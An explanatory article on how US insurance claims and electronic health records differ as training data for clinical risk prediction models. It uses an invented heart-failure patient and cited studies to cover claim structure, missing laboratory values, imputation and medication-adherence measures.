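# Insurance claims versus electronic health records for AI prediction of clinical risk

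## How care becomes an insurance claim and a clinical record

A clinical risk prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to die, return to hospital, develop a disease or run up high costs within a stated period. Developers train these models on the records of past patients, which in the United States are mostly administrative claims and electronic health records (EHRs). Claims are the bills that clinics, hospitals and pharmacies send to an insurer to obtain payment. EHRs are the files that clinicians keep while they treat people, so that a nurse can find a blood pressure that an earlier nurse entered, for example. Because neither kind of record is created for prediction, both may lack information that a model developer needs.

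Long (2026), reviewing methods that sort patients into groups, warns that in both claims and EHRs the groups can reflect where the data came from more than any real clinical difference. Prediction models, unlike these groupings, can be checked against a recorded outcome, but they use the same data, so it helps to understand how those data are produced.

### One patient, four encounters

Mrs Dunn, an invented patient, is 70 and has type 2 diabetes and chronic heart failure, which means her heart pumps too weakly to keep fluid from building up. Her insurer is Medicare, the US federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and she has a separate Medicare drug plan.

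On 3 March she visits her clinic. A nurse weighs her and takes her blood pressure. The doctor types a note saying that she has had two weeks of breathlessness on the stairs, has swollen ankles, and has missed some doses of furosemide, the drug that clears excess fluid, on days when she goes out. All of this enters the EHR. The clinic's claim lists the date, the clinic and doctor, a code for an office visit of moderate complexity, a code for each of her two diseases, and the amount charged. It does not include her weight or her breathlessness.

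The doctor also orders two blood tests, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over roughly three months) and a basic metabolic panel, which includes the kidney marker creatinine. The EHR contains the order and, a day later, the results. The laboratory's claim contains two procedure codes, which would be the same whatever the results were.

The doctor then raises Mrs Dunn's furosemide to 40 mg a day and sends the prescription electronically, which records the drug, dose and instructions in the EHR on 3 March. The pharmacy creates a claim only when she collects the tablets on 6 March. If she had never collected them, the order would still be in the EHR, but there would be no claim for it.

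On 20 April she arrives at the emergency department gasping. The hospital belongs to the same health system as her clinic, so its staff write to the same EHR. If an ambulance had taken her to a rival hospital, that EHR would be missing these records. Over four days the staff add hundreds of entries, including oxygen readings, a high level of BNP (a hormone that a strained heart releases), an ultrasound of the heart, every intravenous dose, nursing notes and a discharge summary. The hospital sends one claim for the stay. The emergency physician, the admitting physician and the cardiologist who read the ultrasound each bill separately, so the admission produces four claims.

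| | In the EHR | In the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic visit, 3 March | Weight 78 kg; blood pressure 138/76; note on breathlessness, swollen ankles, missed doses | Visit code 99214; diagnoses I50.22 (chronic systolic heart failure) and E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications); charge $240, allowed $130 |
| Blood test, 3 March | HbA1c 8.9%; creatinine 1.4 mg/dL | Test codes 83036 and 80048, no values |
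| Prescription | Order of 3 March: furosemide 40 mg daily | Fill of 6 March: drug code, 30 tablets, 30 days' supply |
| Hospital stay, 20–24 April | Oxygen saturation 88%; weight 83 kg; BNP 1,450 pg/mL; heart ejects 30% of its blood per beat; doses given; notes | One hospital claim with principal diagnosis I50.23 (acute on chronic systolic heart failure) and E11.9; three physicians' claims |
| Periods without care | No entries, for whatever reason | No claims, plus a file showing that Medicare covered her every month |

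### The anatomy of a claim

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare. Its *Claim and Claim Line Feed (CCLF) Information Packet (IP)* (2026) defines a claim as a bill that a provider submits for services to a patient over a period of time. One claim can cover several services on several dates, so claims data have two levels. A header lists the patient, the provider, the overall dates and the diagnoses, and a separate line describes each service.

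Nearly all the clinical content of a claim is recorded in three code systems. ICD-10-CM codes name diagnoses. CPT codes, and the wider HCPCS set that includes them, name procedures, visits, tests and equipment. National drug codes (NDCs) identify the exact product and package that a pharmacy dispensed. The Chronic Conditions Data Warehouse, which supplies Medicare files to researchers, notes that a hospital's claim has room for 25 diagnoses and a physician's for 12 (CCW, 2017). It also notes that American providers switched from the older ICD-9 codes on 1 October 2015, so any patient history that crosses that date contains both sets of diagnosis codes. Claims for hospital stays also include a diagnosis-related group, a code that largely determines what Medicare pays for the stay.

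The money fields in a claim need care because a model of "cost" could use any of several figures. The APCD Council's (2023) layout for state databases of all insurers' claims has separate fields for the charge, the allowed amount, the plan's payment, and the patient's co-pay, coinsurance and deductible. Mrs Dunn's clinic, for example, charges $240, but Medicare allows $130, of which it pays $104 and she pays $26. ResDAC, a help centre for users of Medicare data, cautions that charges often differ from what the provider eventually receives.

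Enrolment data are in a separate file. Medicare's version has one row per person per year, with monthly markers for each kind of coverage. The file helps a prediction model interpret months without claims. If Mrs Dunn has no claims in February and the file shows full coverage, she almost certainly had no care that Medicare paid for. Without the file, the lack of claims could also mean that she was not covered that month.

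According to CCW's guide, its claims files generally leave out care under Medicare's private managed-care plans, except hospice care. If Mrs Dunn moved to such a plan, her claims would stop as though she had recovered, and only the enrolment file would show why. CCW also advises against requiring a full twelve months of coverage. Coverage ends at death, so that rule excludes everyone who died during the year, whose records are essential to a mortality model. The better rule is to require coverage for every month the person was alive.

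### From bill to settled claim

Hospitals and other institutions send Medicare their claims in an electronic format called 837I, and physicians and suppliers use a related one, 837P. Regional contractors check each claim against the payment rules, price it, then pay or deny it. According to CMS, they accept or deny an institutional claim as a whole, but can deny one line of a physician's claim and pay the rest.

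If Mrs Dunn's hospital finds that it left a diagnosis off a claim, the system leaves the original claim unedited and issues a cancellation, which reverses it, and an adjustment, which replaces it. According to CMS, the cancellation may be processed weeks or even months before or after the matching adjustment.

In CMS's worked example, one patient has seven institutional records, six of which are versions of the same July stay. The listed payments are $200, $0, $200, $210, $0, $0 and $50, which add up to $660. But one of the $200 records is a cancellation listed without a minus sign, so the analyst has to subtract it, and the true total is $260. Counting each record as a hospital stay would produce an even larger error, giving seven stays instead of two. Many research files include only "final action" claims, the versions left after all corrections, so their users don't have to do this work.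 These files take longer to become available because providers need time to bill and insurers need time to settle.

### Closed and open claims

Providers often bill insurers through a clearinghouse, a company that routes claims to payers, so claims can be collected from the clearinghouse as well as from the insurer. *Use of Open Claims vs Closed Claims in Health Outcomes Research* (Baser, Samayoa and colleagues, 2023) describes the two resulting data products. Closed claims come from insurers, or from employers that pool their health-plan data, and include an enrolment file. Open claims come from clearinghouses, the software that runs medical practices and the firms that link pharmacies to insurers, and do not include an enrolment file.

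Open claims are attractive because they arrive within weeks and can track a person from one insurer to the next. Tracking people across insurers matters because Americans with commercial insurance often switch. Baser and colleagues report that requiring three years of continuous enrolment cut one closed database from 39 million people to 17 million and another from 45 million to 14 million.

The drawback of open claims is that a visit missing from the file may still have happened. This can occur if the provider uses a clearinghouse that does not feed the vendor. If Mrs Dunn's hospital uses one, an open file might show her clinic visit and her furosemide but nothing for April, which would make her look healthy that month. The same visit can also appear twice under different claim numbers, because the vendor captured it from both the provider and the payer.

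Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Baser and colleagues compared one open database with two closed ones across 18 diseases and, after removing duplicates, found no significant differences in typical use of hospitals, emergency departments and outpatient care. This is reassuring about averages but weaker evidence about the individual histories that a model takes in. The open database was also not purely open, since 140 million of its 310 million patients had closed claims in it as well. Li, Saikumar and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Activity Criteria in Stabilizing Patient Cohorts in Open Claims Data*, a 2025 conference abstract, matched people with type 2 diabetes in an open and a closed database on age and gender. They tried several rules that use a minimum of recorded activity as a substitute for enrolment, and none reproduced the closed-claims results. The abstract gives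 only initial findings, without figures, but the concern it raises is sound. An activity rule favours people who use a lot of care, so a model's training data would include too few of the patients who seldom see a doctor.

### The parts of an EHR

By 2024, more than 99% of US acute care hospitals outside the federal system had a certified EHR, the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reported. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) write in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* that EHRs supplement claims with clinical notes, laboratory results and medical history, which are important for care but not necessary for billing.

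For a model developer, the clinical record's contents fall into four kinds. Structured fields have fixed slots for values such as age, weight, blood pressure, allergies and the running list of a patient's problems. Orders record the tests, drugs, scans and referrals a clinician asked for. Results record what came back, usually with a unit and a time. Notes are free text, and Mrs Dunn's missed doses appear only there.

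An order without a result may mean that the patient skipped the blood draw, or that an outside laboratory did the test and faxed the result. The EHR has no enrolment file to help settle such questions. Baser and colleagues observe that open claims resemble EHR data in this respect. EHR entries are timed to the minute, whereas a claim usually gives only the day.

### Judging a prediction

Suppose the hospital wants to predict which heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The prediction time is when the model makes its estimate, here Mrs Dunn's discharge on 24 April, and the model may use only data that exist by then. Her BNP result has been in the EHR for days, but there is no claim for the stay yet because the hospital has not billed for it. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here "yes" if the data show a new admission by 24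 May. The label can differ from what happened, because an admission to another hospital would appear in her claims but might be missing from this EHR.

Suppose the model gives ten patients risks of 60, 50, 40, 35, 30, 25, 20, 18, 12 and 10%. Three of them come back: Mrs Dunn, at 40%, and the patients at 60% and 20%.

The AUC, or c-statistic, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Three returning patients and seven others make 21 pairs. The model ranks the returning patient at 60% above all seven others, Mrs Dunn above six and the patient at 20% above three. It therefore ranks 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

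Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. The five patients with the highest scores had 2.15 expected readmissions and two actual ones. The five with the lowest scores had 0.85 expected readmissions and one actual one. Calibration is good on these numbers, but ten patients are too small a sample to be conclusive.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 40% or above, it flags three patients, two of whom return, so the PPV is 67%. Lowering the threshold to 20% catches all three returning patients but flags seven in total, and the PPV drops to 43%. Researchers apply the same measure to codes. If 100 patients carry a heart failure code and chart review confirms the disease in 85, the code's PPV is 85%.

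Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.76. But the model now predicts 1.5 readmissions where three occurred, and a hospital that flags patients at a predicted risk of 40% would flag nobody. A model can therefore keep its AUC and become useless for clinical decisions, so a study that reports only the AUC doesn't show whether the predicted risks are accurate.

### Who builds on which source

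Insurers hold claims for every member, and they use predictive models widely. State regulators surveyed 93 US health insurers, and their national association, NAIC (2025), found that 84% were using AI or machine learning in some capacity. Humphreys (2025) notes in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the survey counted older statistical methods such as generalized linear models, so the figure does not reflect only newer techniques. Among sellers of individual policies, 43 companies used such models to inform risk adjustment, which shifts money towards plans with sicker members, and 21 were using, planning or exploring them to detect disease. No company had yet put one into production to set prices. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes a newer use, in which the insurer Sun Life identifies members with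 cancer and other costly conditions and steers them towards clinical trials before the largest bills arrive. Medicare also predicts costs from coded diagnoses to set what it pays private plans.

Hospitals build predictive models on their EHRs or, more often, buy them from the EHR's developer. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 80% had models from their EHR's developer. They most commonly used predictive AI to predict inpatients' outcomes, followed by identifying high-risk outpatients for follow-up (87%). Adoption was 86% among hospitals in larger systems, compared with 37% among independent hospitals.

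Healthcare providers can hold claims as well as their own clinical records. CMS sends claims every month to accountable care organisations, which are groups of providers responsible for the cost and quality of their patients' care. For a newly assigned patient who agrees to share her data, CMS can also supply claims from the previous 36 months. An organisation that has just taken on Mrs Dunn could therefore have three years of her claims before its own clinicians had recorded anything about her.

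## Laboratory results and vital signs

Mrs Dunn's HbA1c on 3 March was 8.9%. The laboratory would have sent Medicare the same claim if the result had been 6.8%, good control for someone with diabetes, or 11%, far above any usual target.

A risk prediction model gives the same output for the same inputs, so unless something else in the claims differs, it gives both versions of Mrs Dunn the same risk, which is the average for patients with those claims. For example, 100 patients might have identical claims, though 80 have an HbA1c near 6.8% and a 5% chance of a heart attack, and 20 have an HbA1c near 11% and a 15% chance. A well-trained model gives all 100 a risk of 7%. If seven then have heart attacks, the model is perfectly calibrated for this group. But its AUC within the group is 0.5, because it can't pick out the 20 higher-risk patients, who have three of the seven heart attacks.

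Claims contain even less about vital signs and hospital tests. Clinics don't normally bill for taking a blood pressure, and a hospital's claim for an inpatient stay usually gives a total for laboratory work instead of a line for each test. Mrs Dunn's oxygen saturation of 88% and her high BNP are therefore missing altogether. A probable kidney problem is also missing from her claims. In a woman of 70, a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL corresponds to an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys clear the blood) of about 40; 60 or more is reassuring. If her eGFR stays that low for three months, she has chronic kidney disease, yet her claims list only heart failure and diabetes.

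### Substitutes for a result

Claims can include some results through CPT category II codes, which clinicians can add for quality reporting, usually without payment. AmeriHealth Caritas VIP Care's *Diabetes Coding for HEDIS* (2025), a guide to the measures that score US health plans, lists separate codes for an HbA1c below 7%, from 7% to just under 8%, from 8% to 9%, and above 9%. These codes would distinguish 6.8% from 11%, but not 9.5% from 14%. Health Plan of Nevada lists similar codes for systolic blood pressure (the first of the two numbers) below 130, from 130 to 139, and at 140 or above. Mrs Dunn's 138 would fall in the middle band.

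Few figures exist on how often clinicians add these codes, but indirect evidence suggests that many don't. Health Plan of Nevada's 2026 blood pressure measure still combines claims with medical records, which would be unnecessary if the codes were complete. CMS's *2026 Part B Claims Quality Reporting Quick Start Guide* addresses practices with 15 or fewer clinicians, so a clinic in a large health system, like Mrs Dunn's, has less reason to put quality codes on its Medicare claims. In the 2024 study *A Randomized Controlled Trial Testing the Effects of a Social Needs Navigation Intervention*, which followed Medicaid members with diabetes, the health plan had the dates of HbA1c tests from claims and asked providers and laboratories for the values. Many never sent them, and the researchers had too few results to test their main outcome properly.

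Codes for body mass index (BMI) are more precise, since most cover a single BMI point. But coding rules allow them only alongside a related diagnosis such as obesity, and clinicians often leave that diagnosis out. *Supplementing claims data with outpatient laboratory test results to improve confounding adjustment* (Schneeweiss, Rassen and colleagues, 2012) studied 703,484 people who started cholesterol-lowering drugs between 2005 and 2010. Only 2.9% had a recorded obesity diagnosis in the six months before starting, when about one in three US adults was obese. A model that treats a missing code as normal weight will misclassify most obese patients.

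Treatment and complications are rougher clues to blood sugar control. A patient who fills prescriptions for insulin probably has more advanced diabetes than one who takes only metformin, and a code for diabetic kidney disease suggests years of high blood sugar. But the amount of care a person uses is a poor guide to control. When *Evaluating the relationship between clinical and demographic characteristics of insulin-using people* grouped insulin users by variables found in claims, some groups that used less care had higher average HbA1c.

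Even the basic diagnosis code is more likely to be missing when the disease is mild. In *Evaluating the coding accuracy of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a study of patients with fatty liver disease, the diabetes code was missing for 42% of diabetic patients with an HbA1c between 6.4% and 7.0%, but for only about 2% of those above 7.0%. Most of the uncoded patients in the lower range were taking diabetes drugs, so pharmacy claims would identify many of them. High blood pressure has no such sharp cutoff, but its code can also be missing. In *Use of electronic health records to characterize patients with uncontrolled hypertension*, which covered two US health networks from 2015 to 2018, 17% of people with hypertension in one network and 23% in the other had no diagnosis code and were identified only by their measured blood pressure.

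An insurer can also get results directly from laboratory companies. *Trends and Predictors of Glycemic Control Among Adults With Type 2 Diabetes*, which covers 2011 to 2019, used HbA1c values for Alabama Medicaid members from LabCorp and Quest, which together did about 45% of the programme's laboratory testing. Schneeweiss and colleagues had a similar link to two national laboratories. Of their patients with diabetes, 68% had a claim for an HbA1c test in the six months before treatment, but only 24% had a result in the data.

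### The information in an order

Doctors order tests when something worries them or when a check-up is due, so an order is evidence about the patient's health even before the result comes back. The timing of an order and the absence of one are also evidence. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how strong this signal was. They took the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in a one-year period spanning 2005 and 2006, and tried to predict who would be alive three years after that period ended. They examined 272 common laboratory tests one at a time, adjusting for age, sex and race.

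The first experiment used only whether a patient had a test, not the result. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having the test was associated with the odds of survival. Patients who had one of these tests usually had higher odds of death, and the odds were among the highest for blood gas tests. The other 22 tests were associated with lower odds of death. They included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

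The second experiment compared how well a test's value and its timing predicted survival. One model used the value and any flag marking it as high or low. The other used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind, if there was one. Among the 174 tests for which either model improved on predictions from age, sex and race, timing predicted survival better than the value in 118 (68%). Few people have blood taken at 4 am, for example, unless they are in hospital and someone is worried about them. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at that hour had a three-year survival of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at that time.

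These comparisons don't show that models can do without test results, since value and timing together predicted better than either alone for 127 of the 210 tests with a usable pair of measurements. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, whereas a realistic model would already include diagnoses and whether the patient was in hospital. Timing might add less to such a model, because for white cell counts the clinical setting accounted for part of the association with the hour of the test. The records are also about 20 years old, and ordering habits have changed since.

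The finding matters for claims because an outpatient claim records that a test was done and when. A model can therefore use which tests a patient had, how many, and how far apart. Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers with claims could guess which results were abnormal from short gaps between repeat tests. If Mrs Dunn's doctor repeats her kidney test a week after raising her furosemide, a model can infer some concern from the two claims without seeing the values. In Australian claims from 2005 to 2009, an HbA1c claim was quite informative even without the result. *Validating self-report of diabetes use by participants* found one for 84.7% of people who reported having diabetes and for only 4.8% of those who did not.

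Claims probably retain more of the predictive information in test ordering for long-term mortality than for readmission, because they rarely give the hour of a test. For three-year survival, the time between tests was the best single predictor for 76 of 210 tests, the test result for 56 and the hour for 47. For readmission within 30 days, the hour was best for 46 of 107 tests and the time between tests for only 11. Claims also miss the shortest intervals, since repeat tests within a day mostly happen on hospital wards, where individual tests seldom have their own claim lines.

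### How much the values add

Two studies that added clinical data to models based on diagnosis codes got very different results. In *Incorporating clinical and demographic data into the Elixhauser Comorbidity Model*, Leibner, Katz and colleagues (2024) studied 55,945 internal medicine admissions at a Jerusalem hospital between 2016 and 2019. They started with a standard set of 30 conditions that researchers use to adjust for how ill patients are. They then added vital signs and blood tests from around the time of admission, age, sex, details of earlier stays, and a nurse's rating of the patient's physical and mental state. They fitted the models on 70% of the admissions and tested them on the rest.

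Young, Gauthier-Loiselle and colleagues (2018), in *Development of predictive risk models for major adverse cardiovascular events among patients*, used a database that links claims to EHRs to study 181,619 people aged 50 or over with type 2 diabetes. They used one year of medical claims to predict later heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. When they added as many as 11 risk factors from pharmacy claims, medical records and laboratory results, including HbA1c, the AUC rose by no more than 0.01.

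| Study | Outcome | AUC from codes | AUC with added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibner and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.711 | 0.879 |
| Leibner and colleagues | Intensive care or similar support | 0.683 | 0.768 |
| Leibner and colleagues | Readmission within 30 days | 0.604 | 0.672 |
| Young and colleagues | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, in people with no earlier cardiovascular disease | 0.72 | 0.73 at most |
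| Young and colleagues | The same, in people with earlier cardiovascular disease | 0.70 | 0.71 at most |

Part of the gap comes from the different baselines. The Jerusalem baseline left out age, which was the strongest predictor in Young and colleagues' claims model. Age, sex and earlier hospital stays are available in claims, so the rise from 0.711 to 0.879 overstates what laboratory results and vital signs would add to a good claims model. The strongest predictor of readmission in the enhanced model was a hospital stay in the previous 30 days, which claims would also show once they arrived. The strongest predictor of death was the worst score for mental state on the nurse's scale, although a version of the model without that scale did almost as well.

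The outcome being predicted matters too. When Mrs Dunn arrives at the emergency department, her oxygen saturation measures a problem that could kill her that week, and diagnoses from the previous year can't replace that measurement. High blood sugar, which HbA1c measures, does its damage slowly. By the time it has raised a patient's risk of a heart attack, she may already have complications, which Young and colleagues' model counted from her diagnosis codes. This explanation is limited by their patients' median follow-up of about a year, which is short for judging a slow process.

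The completeness of the added data may be just as important. Hospital staff measure blood pressure, pulse and creatinine in nearly everyone they admit, but outpatient results are often missing. If most of Young and colleagues' patients had no HbA1c value, adding HbA1c could hardly have changed the AUC. Their paper describes the gain in one sentence marked "data not shown", so readers can't tell whether the results were uninformative or mostly missing. Neither study compares claims and EHRs as whole sources, which also differ in clinical notes and in the care they cover.

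Young and colleagues' result is still encouraging for an insurer deciding which members with diabetes to contact, because ranking people by risk from claims alone worked about as well as several published models that need clinical measurements. It would be a mistake to apply the result to a hospital deciding which patients need a monitored bed tonight.

### Missing results in the EHR

Switching from claims to EHR data gives a developer fields for test results, but those fields are often empty. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to follow PREVENT, the American Heart Association's current risk equations, which use cholesterol and kidney function. Their data covered 6,940 adults in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, but they left out cholesterol, eGFR and HbA1c because too many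 patients had no recent value. Requiring those tests would have shrunk the sample and skewed it towards patients with steadier care.

The finished model used eight predictors, including age, smoking, systolic blood pressure and whether the patient took any cardiovascular drug. It reached an AUC of 0.73 and was well calibrated in the data used to build it, predicting events in 30.1% of patients when 29.6% had one. An extra 20 mmHg or so of blood pressure was associated with 13% higher odds of an event, while taking a cardiovascular drug was associated with 82% higher odds. Harris and colleagues attribute the drug effect to the illness that led to the prescription. Pharmacy claims would capture much of the information in the drug predictor, but they would lack blood pressure and most of the smoking data.

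Gaps of this size are common but not universal. Harris and colleagues cite a Duke University validation in which about 52% of patients had no cholesterol results. *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results* found that in a Japanese multi-hospital database, 43.9% of patients had no HbA1c result in the 90 days before a prescription, but only 12.8% had no blood glucose result. Primary care records in Alberta were much more complete, with HbA1c values for 88% of patients and cholesterol values for at least 91%, according to *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance*. Family doctors routinely order these tests when monitoring people with high blood pressure, which probably explains much of the difference.

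Recorded values also contain errors. *Comparison of physical examination and laboratory data* (Ko, Hu and colleagues, 2020) compared EHR entries for 225 working adults with research measurements. BMI agreed almost perfectly. Average systolic blood pressure differed by less than 1 mmHg, but individual readings agreed only moderately, partly because the clinic usually took one reading while the researchers averaged three after a rest. A model trained on single clinic readings will therefore tend to underestimate how strongly a patient's usual blood pressure predicts risk.

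### Filling the gaps

Most models need a value in every field. Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. The simplest method fills in a normal result. A more careful method predicts the value from the patient's other data, and multiple imputation makes several such predictions to preserve the uncertainty.

Leibner and colleagues replaced missing test results with normal values, even for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that was missing in 44% of admissions. They reasoned that a hospital doctor who skips a test probably expects a normal result or doesn't need the result yet. That is plausible on a ward, where blood tests are easy to order. It is much less plausible for the patients in Harris and colleagues' study, whose missing cholesterol results may mean they have lost touch with preventive care. Filling in normal values for these patients could make neglected patients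 look healthy.

Predicting a missing value works only if the other data contain enough information about it. Harris and colleagues tried this for blood pressure, but their predictions explained only 11% of its variation. The margin of error was about 37 mmHg, so an estimate of 138 mmHg would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 101 to 175 mmHg. The researchers excluded the 761 patients without a reading instead of using the predictions.

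Schneeweiss and colleagues had already shown the same weakness in claims data in 2012. Using diagnoses, procedures and patient characteristics, they could predict very well who had an outpatient test for cholesterol or HbA1c, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.93. But their models explained only 14% to 17% of the variation in the test results, even though they could also use later heart attacks and deaths. Using later events is legitimate when filling gaps in data for a study of drug effects, but a model making a prediction in advance can't use them because they haven't happened yet.

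Imputation has a more basic limit when claims are the only input. Any HbA1c estimated from Mrs Dunn's claims will be the same whether her actual value is 6.8% or 11%, because her claims are the same in both cases. Imputation can fill in the HbA1c field that a model requires, but it can't recover the difference between the two cases.

A missingness indicator is an extra yes-or-no variable that marks whether a result is absent, which lets the model learn from the absence itself. Schneeweiss and colleagues advise against it because an absent result can mean that the doctor saw no need for the test, that the patient never had it done, or that the laboratory did it but didn't send the result to the database. Their concern was bias in comparisons between drugs. A prediction model can still use the indicator when the causes are mixed, provided the mixture stays the same once the model is in use.

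Whether an insurer has a laboratory result for a patient often doesn't reflect the patient's health. In one state, only 2% of patients had a result for LDL cholesterol, and some states had few results because the two laboratories supplying the data did not operate there. If the insurer signed a contract with a local laboratory, an indicator for having a result would change for thousands of people with no change in their health. In another state, 24% of patients had a claim for an LDL test but 51% had a result, apparently because many doctors there received a fixed payment per patient and did not bill for each test. Using separate markers for a billed test and a received result can reduce this confusion in a model trained on linked data, but it would still be unclear whether a patient with no claim was healthy, had skipped the test or had it under a fixed payment.

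## Medicines prescribed, dispensed and taken

Prescribing, dispensing and taking a medicine are three separate events. The EHR records the prescription and the claims record the dispensing, as with Mrs Dunn's furosemide, but neither directly records the doses a patient takes.

Claims give some evidence of adherence, which is how closely patients take their medicines as agreed with the prescriber, even though lists of what claims lack often include it. Pharmacy claims hold a dated history of refills that most EHRs don't have, and a patient who has collected no tablets for six months is probably not taking any. But claims can't show whether she took the tablets she did collect, or why she stopped collecting them. Suppose Mrs Dunn picks up more furosemide on 5 April, the day after her first 30 tablets should run out. Her claims then show an unbroken supply up to her admission on 20 April. Only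 her doctor's note in the EHR shows that she misses doses when she goes out.

### Turning refills into a number

Researchers usually summarise refills with one of two measures. The medication possession ratio (MPR) is the total days' supply dispensed in a period divided by the number of days in the period. The proportion of days covered (PDC) is the share of days on which the patient had medicine in hand, counted from the first fill in the period to the period's end. The Pharmacy Quality Alliance (PQA), which develops the adherence measures that Medicare uses to rate health and drug plans, prefers PDC. PQA's *Adherence Measures* gives 80% as the standard threshold, though New Hampshire Medicaid's *Proportion of Days Covered (PDC) Calculations* sets 90% for the antiretroviral drugs that treat HIV.

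A patient who collects a 30-day supply on days 1, 35 and 80 of a 120-day window has medicine on days 1 to 30, 35 to 64 and 80 to 109. That is 90 days out of 120, a PDC of 75%, so she counts as non-adherent. If she also bought a 30-day supply for cash on day 110, and the pharmacy sent no claim, she had medicine for the last 11 days of the window too. Her true PDC would then be 101 out of 120, or 84%, which is above the cut-off.

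MPR gives a higher figure than PDC. With all four fills, MPR is 120 days' supply over 120 days, or 100%, even though the patient had no medicine for 19 of those days, because it counts the 19 tablets left over at the end. Some versions also end the measurement period when the last recorded fill runs out. With only the three claims, that gives 90 days out of 109, or 83%, for a patient whose PDC is 75%. Pharmacy Times' *Emerging Trends in Adherence and Quality Measurement* cites such features as reasons that MPR tends to overestimate adherence. PDC also accounts for early refills. If the patient had collected her second supply on day 25, the method in the World Pharmacy Council's *Best Practice Measurement of Medication Adherence* (2020) would start counting it on day 31, when the first supply ran out.

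Both measures depend on dates and quantities that the pharmacy enters. Healthcare Economist's *Why your measurement of medication adherence may be flawed* (2026) notes that the billing date may differ from the day the patient receives the drug, particularly with automatic refills and mail order. Claims also leave out dosing instructions. If Mrs Dunn's doctor phones and tells her to halve her dose, 30 tablets will last 60 days and her PDC will drop to 50%, even though she is following the doctor's instructions.

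### False non-adherence

A patient can have a low proportion of days covered (PDC) because they skipped doses, changed dose, stopped on medical advice, used a hospital's supply during an admission, or paid cash. Medicare's ratings staff confirmed in a January 2025 email that the Pharmacy Quality Alliance's (PQA's) method "does not account for medication discontinuations". The email appears in *Administrative Record* (2026), a court filing in a case involving the insurer Clover Health.

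*Blood Pressure Control Among Adherent vs Nonadherent Medicare Patients With Hypertension* (2026) covered 5,206 patients of one Colorado health system who had filled at least two prescriptions for common blood pressure drugs in 2023. Among patients with a proportion of days covered (PDC) of 80% or more, 77.2% had a blood pressure below 140/90 at their last primary care visit of the year, compared with 73.5% of those below the cut-off. The researchers then read the charts of 20 randomly chosen patients who had missed the cut-off and found a dose change or a period when the drug had been stopped in 10 of them. Twenty charts are too few to give a reliable rate, and a single blood pressure reading is a crude measure of a year's control. Some patients may also take their tablets more carefully in the week before an appointment. Still, a gap of 3.7 percentage points is small for a measure meant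 to separate treated patients from untreated ones.

A high proportion of days covered (PDC) can also be misleading. Patients who used a mail-order pharmacy had about twice the odds of reaching a PDC of 80%, and automatic refills could give a patient a perfect PDC even if she took none of the medicine.

These errors enter a prediction model as if they were patient behaviour. Suppose 200 patients have a recorded PDC of 75%. Half of them miss doses and have a 20% risk of going into hospital next year. The other half bought some of their tablets for cash and have a 10% risk. A model that can't distinguish the two groups will predict the average risk, 15%, for everyone. If a new discount scheme then doubles the number of cash buyers, the average risk at that PDC falls to about 13%, but the model will still predict 15%. Developers can reduce the problem by using the PDC itself, or the refill dates,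 instead of a yes-or-no cut-off. That avoids the sudden jump at 80%, but the cash purchases are still missing from the data.

### What pharmacy claims miss

Insurance claims can miss dispensed drugs even when a patient is continuously enrolled. In *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases*, Cepeda, Fife and colleagues (2017) linked a large commercial claims database to a pharmacy database that recorded every sale, however the customer paid. They studied opioids, diuretics, antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants over a year in which every patient had continuous medical and pharmacy cover. The claims lacked 25% of the dispensings in the pharmacy data, and for 19% of patients they lacked all of them.

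Patients paid cash for only 14% of the missing dispensings. Medicare had paid for 24% and commercial insurers for 60%. Nearly half of the missing commercial fills were for people with more than one health plan, so the claim had probably gone to the other insurer. Patients aged 65 and over were affected most. The database had none of the relevant fills for 40% of them, largely because Medicare had paid. A developer who trains a model on commercial claims and includes older members will misclassify many treated people as untreated.

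Cepeda and colleagues also calculated how missing fills affect an estimated risk. Suppose a drug truly doubles the risk of an event, from 7% to 14%, and the data wrongly list 20% of its users as non-users. Those users raise the apparent risk among non-users to about 8%, and the risk ratio shrinks from 2 to 1.7. If the data misclassify 40% of users, it shrinks to 1.5. The same error makes the drug a weaker predictor, at least when the missing fills are unrelated to the outcome. If sicker patients are more likely to pay cash, the direction of the error is hard to guess.

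Missing fills can have a modest effect on average PDC. In *Estimation of Missed Statin Prescription Use in an Administrative Claims Dataset*, funded by the drug company Amgen, adding the missing fills raised mean PDC for cholesterol-lowering statins from 74.0% to 76.0%. Errors for individual patients can still be large, as with the day-110 purchase.

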